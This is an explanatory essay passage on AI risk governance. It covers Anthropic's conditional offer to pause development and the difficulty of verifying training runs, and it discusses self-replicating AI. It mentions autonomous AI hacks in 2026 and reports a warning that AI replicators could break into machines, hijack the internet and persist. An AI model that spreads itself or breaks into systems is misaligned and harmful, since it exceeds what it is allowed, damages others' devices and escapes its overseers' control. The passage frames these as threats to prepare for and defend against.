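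Anthropic slowed some of its testing after the break-ins of summer 2026, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* reported, but it and its rivals kept training and releasing new models. Anthropic has said it would slow or pause development if the other leading laboratories verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change who was ahead. In a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, the company conceded that inspection regimes for other technologies took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". It also considers training runs much easier to hide than what earlier arms treaties covered. There were few mirror-life researchers, and no company had invested in the dangerous step, but neither is true of AI.

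Defenders against self-replicating AI may have one advantage over defenders against mirror bacteria, because the early versions could be weak. Zhou and Freeman, quoted in The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, call slow replicators a "bellwether" for faster ones that could break into better-protected machines. People could study a slow one in the wild, disconnect the devices it used and repair the weakness it exploited, as they have done with computer worms since 1988. This would work only if the slow ones came first and somebody noticed them. Zhou and Freeman also advise preparing for such replicators to remain permanently.
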